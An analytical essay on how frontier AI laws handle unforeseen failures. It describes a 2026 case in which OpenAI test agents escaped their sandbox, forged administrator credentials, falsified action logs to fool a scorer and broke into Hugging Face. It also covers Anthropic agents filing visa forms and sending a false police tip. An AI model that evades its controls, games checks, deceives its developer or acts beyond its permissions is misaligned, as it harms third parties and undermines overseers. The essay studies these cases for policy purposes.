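# Designing frontier AI rules to withstand unforeseen failures

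## Why rules written for known failures miss new ones

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models, and the companies that train them. California's governor signed the first American state law of this kind in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The European Union's duties for such models date from August 2025. These laws work largely by listing which companies have duties, which harms those companies must guard against and which events they must report. Lawmakers based these lists on what they expected to go wrong.

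An unforeseen failure is a kind of failure that a rule's writers did not have in mind, even if an expert had predicted it. How law should cope with such failures became a more practical question in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers on their own, had broken containment. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) counts among these cases the July breach in which OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

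### From a worry to a duty

Legislators begin with a worry, for example that a model might help someone build a biological weapon. Courts need something more definite to enforce, so legislators attach a duty to a trigger, the condition that brings the duty into force. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two main kinds of trigger. The first is size, and it applies to a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and took in more than $500 million the year before. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The second is an event, and it requires the developer to report any of four listed "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days.

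The number of arithmetic operations is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the danger lawmakers want to address. California State Assembly staff, in their analysis of the bill, described its targets as the developers of the most powerful and expensive models, then in the same sentence turned to the proxy, an extraordinary amount of computing power.

There are good reasons for the substitution. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year and consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A number does far better on all three than a phrase such as "dangerous model". The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer made the point with road signs. "Speed Limit 55" is far easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", even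 though some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is not.

SB 53 also limits which harms count. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The safety frameworks and the risk assessments both depend on this definition.

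*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the safety policies AI companies write for themselves omit serious psychological harm that builds up in vulnerable people through long use of a model. Thousands of people could suffer this harm without a single incident ever occurring. California's legislators may well have left it out of their statute on purpose, since a law about catastrophes need not cover everything. But a developer that met every duty tied to catastrophic risk would have had no reason under those duties to look for it.

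### When the proxy comes apart from the purpose

LawAI calls this "governance misspecification", meaning that a legal rule relies on a proxy term or metric that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from technical AI safety. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which were easier to measure. The agent learned to score higher by driving in tight circles and collecting the same power-ups over and over. Safety researchers would call winning the race the "ideal specification", the points the "design specification" and the circling the "revealed specification". In law, the counterparts are a rule's purpose, its text, and its effects once officials and courts have applied it.

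The clearest historical case in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wanted to settle a long dispute over home taping, which record companies called illegal and makers of recording equipment defended. The compromise let people copy as much music as they liked but added a royalty to the price of digital copying equipment. Congress expected digital audio tape recorders to become common in homes and wrote elaborate rules for "digital audio recording devices". The rules covered only devices that could copy "digital musical recordings". Congress defined that term to leave out anything stored on an object that also holds computer programs, which in practice excluded music on hard drives.

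The tape recorder never caught on. When the recording industry's association sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that only copied music from a computer's hard drive, a federal appeals court held that the Rio fell outside the Act's definition. The judges followed the text even though they acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", because any device could escape the royalty by passing the music through a computer first.

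Congress knew about hard drives, since it explicitly excluded them, so careless drafting doesn't quite explain the gap. It had not foreseen that computers would become the place where people kept their music. The more precisely it described the machine it expected, the less useful the law was when a different one arrived.

A rule that misses conduct it was meant to reach, as this one did, is underinclusive. A rule can also be overinclusive, covering conduct it was not meant to reach. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but defined them so broadly that the law covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal and replace it.

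Some gaps in rules open because people look for them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was never strictly in orbit. AI companies have milder reasons to work towards whatever a rule measures. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser et al. (2026) describe whole development pipelines organised around public benchmarks and safety audits. When a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models, or a developer games a test, the usual remedy is to build a better one. Gasser et al. object that this keeps regulators permanently a step behind a process that regulators helped to create.

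These cases show how a rule fails but give little evidence of how often. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* presents them as representative illustrations and acknowledges that it makes no thorough comparison with rules outside emerging technology. Its argument that AI is an especially bad case rests instead on how poorly even the people who build frontier models understand how they work, which forces lawmakers to rely on rough proxies more than usual.

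The paper recommends using fewer proxies, writing the purpose into the law, reviewing the law regularly and updating it fast. SB 53 already contains versions of two of these remedies: a yearly review of definitions and an instruction to courts to construe the act liberally in line with its purposes. That instruction might help with an ambiguous phrase, but it is hard to see how a court could use it to stretch a figure like 10^26. The paper acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on purpose clauses and that agencies often treat reviews as box-ticking. Review also helps only once somebody has noticed the gap, which may not happen until an unexpected failure occurs.

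### Three kinds of ignorance

How well a rule-writer can prepare for a failure depends on what is unknown about it. In the easiest case, people know the odds. Suppose a developer tries one known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) 10,000 times, and it works 30 times. The failure rate is about 0.3% per attempt, and a regulator who finds that too high can set a lower limit.

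People can often name a possible outcome without knowing how likely it is. For example, a terrorist group might use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. All three American state laws list weapons of this type first, but there is no series of past cases from which to calculate a probability, and informed people disagree widely about it. Lawmakers can still name the danger and require safeguards, and they can choose how strict to be by using decision rules that don't require known probabilities.

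There are also outcomes that nobody has imagined, and examples of these are available only in hindsight. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites the finding that models which produce insecure computer code also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively in settings unrelated to code. Few people listing hazards a few years earlier would have included this. Kolt (2024) calls the extreme cases "algorithmic black swans", after the term for rare, high-impact events that take people by surprise, and proposes principles of "preparedness" for them.

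Deep uncertainty is a state in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Kolt and colleagues argue that AI regulation operates under deep uncertainty because capabilities appear abruptly and failures spread between connected systems. They use FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to show that forecasts of capability have a poor record. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain beyond AI for at least several years, but OpenAI's o3 model soon solved over 25% of them, up from 2% for earlier models.

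This section is mainly about outcomes that nobody imagined and outcomes that some specialist imagined but lawmakers did not. A statute works in much the same way in either case.

All three states use the word "foreseeable" in defining catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. Kolt and colleagues argue that the EU wording largely ignores how unpredictably risks cascade. The criticism is fair but can go too far. Foreseeability normally depends on what a careful company could have anticipated at the time, so it should cover more risks as knowledge grows, and the word "actual" in the EU definition covers unforeseen effects once they have happened. A law also couldn't sensibly order a company to assess a risk that no one can name, so any protection against such a risk has to come from parts of the rule that do not depend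 on naming it.

### Robust, resilient and adaptive

A robust rule still works acceptably when the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong. For example, a law that requires hospitals to keep an offline copy of their patient records is robust because the copy is useful whether the originals are lost to a flood, a cyberattack or a mistake by an AI agent that did not exist when the law passed. Resilience is the ability of the thing governed, here the hospital, to withstand damage and recover, as when it restores its records and reopens the next morning. An adaptive rule is one that officials revise as they learn, perhaps by shortening the permitted gap between copies.

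Writers on AI policy do not always distinguish robustness from resilience. Mengesha uses "robustness" both for policies that keep working when their assumptions fail and for society's capacity to absorb shocks. The two are connected, since Mengesha argues that AI companies' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens after it fails, when even prevention that works 99% of the time is unlikely to contain everything. Still, an industry can have robust rules without being resilient, or be resilient despite poor rules.

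Kolt and colleagues favour adaptive rules, which respond to feedback while keeping their larger goals. American export controls on supercomputers show that revising a rule may not be enough. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, it raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. But by the late 1990s engineers could link cheap computers that the controls didn't cover into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The government had updated the limit each time but kept assuming that a powerful computer was a single machine. Controls of this type stayed in force until 2006.

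Planners can test a rule for robustness before it takes effect. Conventionally, they forecast what will happen and pick the policy that suits the forecast. Mengesha instead recommends Robust Decision Making, which runs each candidate policy through hundreds of plausible futures to find the conditions under which it fails. People have to write those futures, so the method cannot include an outcome that nobody has thought of. But a policy that works in hundreds of dissimilar futures depends on fewer specific assumptions, so it is more likely, though not certain, to work in a future that nobody foresaw.

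Robust rules are also harder to apply. "Drive safely" applies to any vehicle on any road, but it gives a driver or a judge much less guidance than a numerical speed limit does.

### Four laws

Most of the examples below come from four laws. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and later approved amendments that bring it close to California's law. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. The duties, deadlines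 and fines below come from the statutes themselves. The two newer statutes are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The EU's AI Act states its duties for the most capable general-purpose models in broad terms. The details, including the reporting deadlines, are in a voluntary Code of Practice, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026 ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", The Next Web, August 2026).

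| Law | In force | Main duties | Reporting deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Framework, model reports and incident reports as in California; file a disclosure statement with the state | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
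| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Evaluate models; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code of Practice) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

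The three American laws define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents almost word for word the same way. That spares companies a good deal of trouble, but it also means that a failure outside California's definitions will fall outside New York's and Illinois's too. The European list of harms is longer, and includes damage to fundamental rights and to the environment, but it can also omit a new kind of failure. Each working part of these laws, from the choice of who is covered to the powers officials hold after an accident, therefore has to be judged by how it handles a failure that is not on the list.

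## The Hugging Face breach and the definitions of a reportable incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. California officials later concluded that OpenAI had no legal duty to report the breach to the state. OpenAI did report it to European regulators, as EU rules arguably required. New York's and Illinois's laws, which share California's list of reportable events, had not yet taken effect.

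### From a hacking test to a real attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and return with a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 explains that the company switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to see what its models could do at their best. For safety, it relied on isolating the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct route to the internet. The agents installed any software they needed through a shared internal service.

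OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but agents could see traces of one another's activity in that service, and on 8 July they began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers, from the nonprofit evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available in a version with more safeguards.

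Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that nobody could break into 30% to 40% of the target programs through the specified flaw. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they expected the scoring system to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so hundreds of them went looking for information about this check. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

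The search led the agents to Hugging Face, where they thought other runs of the test might be stored. They used a previously unknown flaw in the shared service to reach the internet, then found Hugging Face login credentials that were publicly available online. On 11 July an agent started running its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines, and about 700 agents eventually joined in. They copied private code and some private data. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Most had stopped running a day earlier, and the investigators could not establish why.

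In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as trying to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. This account of motives is less certain than the broad outline of events. The investigators could not read all of the about 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, and the agreed scope excluded whether its safeguards and response were adequate.

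### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own servers, shut it down and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

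OpenAI found the connection only after a separate alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking its own research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate but incomplete, because Hugging Face had ended the attack six days before that team's alert.

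OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the problems it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of incident response did not know about the message board and had not understood why the agents' communication mattered. A new message board appeared on 8 July.

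OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. In safety work they would count as near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. A regulator who knew about them might have asked why the tests were starting again, but no American law required OpenAI to report them.

### Three categories that wait for an injury

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events. Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena compared the breach with each event in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. Three of the four require actual harm, and the breach did not cause enough harm to qualify.

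One definition covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. OpenAI's account describes stolen credentials, code and data at Hugging Face, and neither company reported an injury.

Another category covers "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The statute doesn't define loss of control, but the phrase presumably fits hundreds of agents attacking another company's servers for days without their developer knowing. The breach still falls outside this category because nobody was hurt.

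The last of the three covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The breach comes close to meeting this definition, since the agents both carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and escaped their developer's control. But the harm must also exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials, which is expensive but nowhere near that scale.

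These requirements make reporting depend heavily on luck. If the agents had decided that a hospital held the information they wanted, and their intrusion had fatally delayed a patient's treatment, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control within 15 days, even though the failures inside the company would have been the same.

### Deceiving the developer

The remaining category, which does not require injury or damage, applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

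**Deception.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had developed a technique that made their records show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, contained such falsified entries, all apparently small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, never about fooling people.

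OpenAI could argue that this was cheating in an exam, not deceiving the company. It is a weak argument, because OpenAI uses the score to judge how dangerous its models are, so an agent that fools the scorer misleads OpenAI. The agents also forged credentials, which OpenAI's software accepted as an administrator's. No court has decided whether a forged digital credential is a "deceptive technique", but a court would not have to strain to say so. (An agent also attached an innocuous description to a malicious change it proposed to Hugging Face's code. That was deceptive too, but it doesn't count here because the victim was not the developer.)

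**Subverting controls or monitoring.** The forged credentials gave agents powers that OpenAI had withheld from them, which is a very clear case of subverting a control. The falsified records are harder to classify because the check they were meant to defeat did not exist. But the statute refers to techniques used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which seems to describe what the techniques were meant to do, whether or not they succeeded.

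Journalists and lawyers disagreed most directly about the exclusion for evaluations. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the statute "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports them. The exclusion covers only behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" refers back to a model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls.

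An exclusion of that size is sensible because developers sometimes give a model an opportunity to disable its own monitoring, then check whether it lies about having done so. It would be silly to make them file an incident report each time the test worked. ExploitGym, by contrast, was designed to elicit attacks on an assigned program. Its instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method. KQED's reading would make the words "designed to elicit this behavior" redundant. It also overlooks that the legislature attached the exclusion to the deception category alone, so a death during an evaluation would still be reportable.

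Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest condition to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds something to the risk. But OpenAI itself called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", and one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot". Hundreds of agents carried out a real attack that nobody had asked for, and a similar attack on a bank or a power company could plausibly cause a billion dollars of damage.

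Whether the breach meets this condition depends on the baseline for measuring the increase in risk, which the statute does not specify. If the baseline is what OpenAI believed before the breach, the condition is easy to meet, since the company had thought its sandbox would hold. If it is the danger the models already posed, the breach revealed a risk without adding to it. The verb "demonstrates" fits the first reading slightly better, but a company's lawyers could defend either.

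The August evidence makes a reasonable case that OpenAI had a duty to report. But at a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that receives the reports, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This was 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified records. A Cal OES spokesperson later said the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but incidents in which a company's own models break into another business are a much narrower category.

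### What a report would have added

If the law had applied, OpenAI would probably have had until 4 August to report the incident, 15 days after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. Two weeks before that deadline, it had already published more than the law would have required. The state's form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report would have been exempt from California's public records law, under the section reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack.

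So in this case the public missed little information because of the gap in the definition. But OpenAI's disclosure is not strong evidence that voluntary disclosure works, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating who was behind it. In other cases the victim may not notice the attack, or may not want to publicise it. Mission Local notes that Reuters later tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own during the summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that none of these events triggered California's law either.

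The state had other ways to respond. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and on 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", Los Angeles Times, November 2026). This is consistent with Snow's testimony, because a failure can be foreseeable and still be missing from a list of reportable events. Unlike the lawsuit, a report in June or early July might have come before the damage.

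### Europe's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. It defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

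This list also requires harm to have occurred, but its threshold is far lower than California's. A single serious injury is enough, and "indirectly" allows for a long chain of causes. Even so, the breach does not clearly qualify. It injured nobody and caused no known disruption of critical infrastructure. If the agents exposed personal data, they may have caused a violation of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU. But when Hugging Face published its disclosure, it was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' data. The cost of rebuilding its systems might count as serious harm to property, but the Act does not specify how large the loss must be.

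The voluntary Code of Practice gives a clearer answer. Its deadlines for a first report run from the moment a company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report | Present in the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No sign of it |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days | Yes |
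| Death | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Possibly, for property or personal data |

The five-day category describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly. OpenAI has signed the Code, so its deadline would have fallen on 25 July, five days after it recognised that its agents might have been involved. But the Act's definition does not list cyberattacks separately, so a company that had not signed the Code could argue that it had to report an attack only if the attack also caused one of the four harms in the Act.

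Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. They note that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

The Act's exemption for research is one reason to worry about future incidents. It covers research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Some lawyers argue that this exempts tests like OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026). The argument is weaker for the Hugging Face breach than it might be for the next one, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market and some of its agents took part in the attack. If OpenAI had been testing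 only the research model, which supplied about 95% of the agents, it would have had a much better claim to the exemption, even though the attack would have looked much the same to Hugging Face.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The attack hit a functioning company, but OpenAI had intended to keep its test inside one of those settings. Read literally, the provision could therefore treat a developer whose containment failed more leniently than one that openly arranged a real-world trial. The Commission can reasonably reply that breaking into another company's servers is not testing in any ordinary sense, whatever the developer had planned. No court has yet chosen between these readings.

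The Commission may soon have to. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. Its power to fine developers of these models began only on 2 August, which may complicate any penalty for the July breach.

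### What the drafters took for granted

Most of these definitions assume that harm occurs before there is anything to report. That suits a sudden accident, where the injury is usually the first sign anyone outside the company could know about. But the Hugging Face breach developed over two months, and OpenAI had evidence at several points that its agents were getting past its controls, which a list of incidents based on injuries didn't cover.

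The definitions also lean towards harm that follows a model's release. The California Legislature's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", and Europe's exemption covers work done before a model reaches the market. California's law does take some account of unreleased models. Its definition of a frontier model depends on training, not release, and the incident form has a question about internal use. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But these summaries cover a developer's own risk assessments and are not prompted by something going wrong, so a company that fails to recognise a warning may have nothing to put in one.

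The deception category rests on a different assumption, that the developer already understands what happened. To determine whether it had to report, OpenAI needed to know whether its agents had deceived it, what they were trying to achieve and what the episode implied about future catastrophes. Answering those questions took outside investigators, more than a thousand transcripts and several weeks. In early July, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service, but the leaders of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law should not require this kind of knowledge before a report, because reporting is supposed to produce it.

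Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists a change that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". According to the same analysis, the reporting system is meant to catch potential harms before they grow into catastrophes. The change makes that difficult, because a category that requires a death can help prevent later deaths but gives no warning of the first.

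There were reasonable arguments for narrow definitions. An expert group appointed by the governor had advised lawmakers to concentrate on risks that go beyond those of existing technology. Cal OES must review every incident report that a developer submits, and a vague reporting duty could make the important ones hard to find among hundreds of reports of minor software faults. Companies also need to know what they must report, and the threshold of "more than 50 people" is at least clear.

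Politics also shaped SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier and more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED after the breach that he had worked with the governor on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". This is a fair defence of the compromise, because a vetoed bill requires no reports, and SB 53 gave California a reporting system that it could later extend. It is a weak defence of the definition itself, and Wiener doesn't consider the work finished. He told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked the state in August to extend SB 53 to serious incidents involving models still under training or evaluation.

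## Reporting duties that do not list failures in advance

If California added the Hugging Face breach to its definition of a critical safety incident, a similar breach would be reportable, but the next new kind of failure might not be. Regulators in four older fields tie reporting to something broader than a list of failures. In American drug trials, the trigger is a departure from what the company expected. In chemicals law, it is information that suggests a substantial risk. For automated cars, it is simply that the system was running before a crash, and in aviation it is a near miss.

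The Hugging Face breach is one test of whether these triggers would work for frontier AI. A smaller episode at Anthropic is in some ways a harder test because it did almost no damage.

### Twenty visa applications

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that officials processed none of them and that the model did not hack the department's systems. The applications were incomplete, and *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model submitted them after practice environments failed to load.

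Anthropic published a report the next day that also described a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company had told its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report, which is quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic's engineers had made the same mistake as California's legislators, on a much smaller scale, by writing a list that left out what happened.

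*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) explains that Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. Neither episode comes close to meeting California's current definition, because nobody was hurt and the false statements went to outsiders, not to the developer.

### Departure from expectation

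A company that tests a new drug on people in the United States normally gives the doctors running the trial an "investigator brochure", which describes the drug's known and suspected effects. The federal rules in eCFR's *IND safety reporting* require the company to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and every doctor testing the drug, about any suspected reaction that is both "serious" and "unexpected". The company has 15 days after deciding that an event qualifies, or seven days after first receiving the information if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening.

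A reaction is unexpected if the brochure omits it or does not list it "at the specificity or severity that has been observed". For example, if the brochure mentions only hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. A reaction is also unexpected if the brochure says only that similar drugs cause it. Keeping the brochure vague therefore does not help a company avoid urgent reports. It can avoid one only by describing the hazard precisely beforehand, in which case the FDA already knows about it.

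The report that California requires with each new frontier model is a rough counterpart to the brochure. If a developer wrote there that its models "may sometimes work around restrictions", a break-in at another company by hundreds of agents would still count as unexpected under the drug rule's standard. The counterpart is incomplete because the agents in the breach mostly ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A trigger of this type would need a filed document for internal models too.

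The drug rule still lists outcomes, but it leaves their causes open. "Serious" reactions include death, a stay in hospital, lasting incapacity, birth defects and other important medical events that doctors judge to endanger the patient. Listing outcomes works well for drugs because a new drug usually harms people in ways that doctors already recognise as harm. A complete list would be much harder to write for AI models, which can also corrupt data, mislead officials or disable a safeguard.

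Some drug effects are hard to recognise because they resemble the illness. In 1993, five of the 15 hepatitis B patients in a trial of fialuridine died after the drug damaged their livers, the organ that hepatitis B attacks. Warning signs in earlier trials had looked like the patients' underlying disease. The current rule deals with such cases by requiring companies to report an event when an "aggregate analysis", a count across the whole trial, indicates that it is more frequent among patients who took the drug than among those who did not. OpenAI faced a similar difficulty on 4 July, when its agents' traffic knocked out a shared service. Because outages look much alike, a pattern across many test runs might have been easier to recognise than a single outage.

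The rule brings information to the FDA long before a drug reaches the market, including worrying results from animal and laboratory tests, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts much of the equivalent work on AI. But companies also send many useless reports. Jarow and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, audited 160 urgent reports from cancer-drug trials and judged only 22 informative. The FDA had amended the rule in 2010 partly to reduce such reports. Companies tend to over-report because they risk a penalty for withholding a report that matters and lose little by sending one that doesn't.

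### Information that suggests a substantial risk

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals, requires a company to "immediately inform" the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that one of its chemicals presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty applies even if no injury or other event has occurred. The only exception is for information the company knows the EPA already has. EPA guidance generally allows 30 days to report and warns companies not to wait for conclusive proof.

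The EPA's guidance also treats a company as having "obtained" information as soon as any employee who can appreciate its significance obtains it. Under that approach, OpenAI could not have excused its silence in early July on the grounds that the leaders of incident response were unaware of the message board, though it could have argued that its responders had not appreciated the board's significance.

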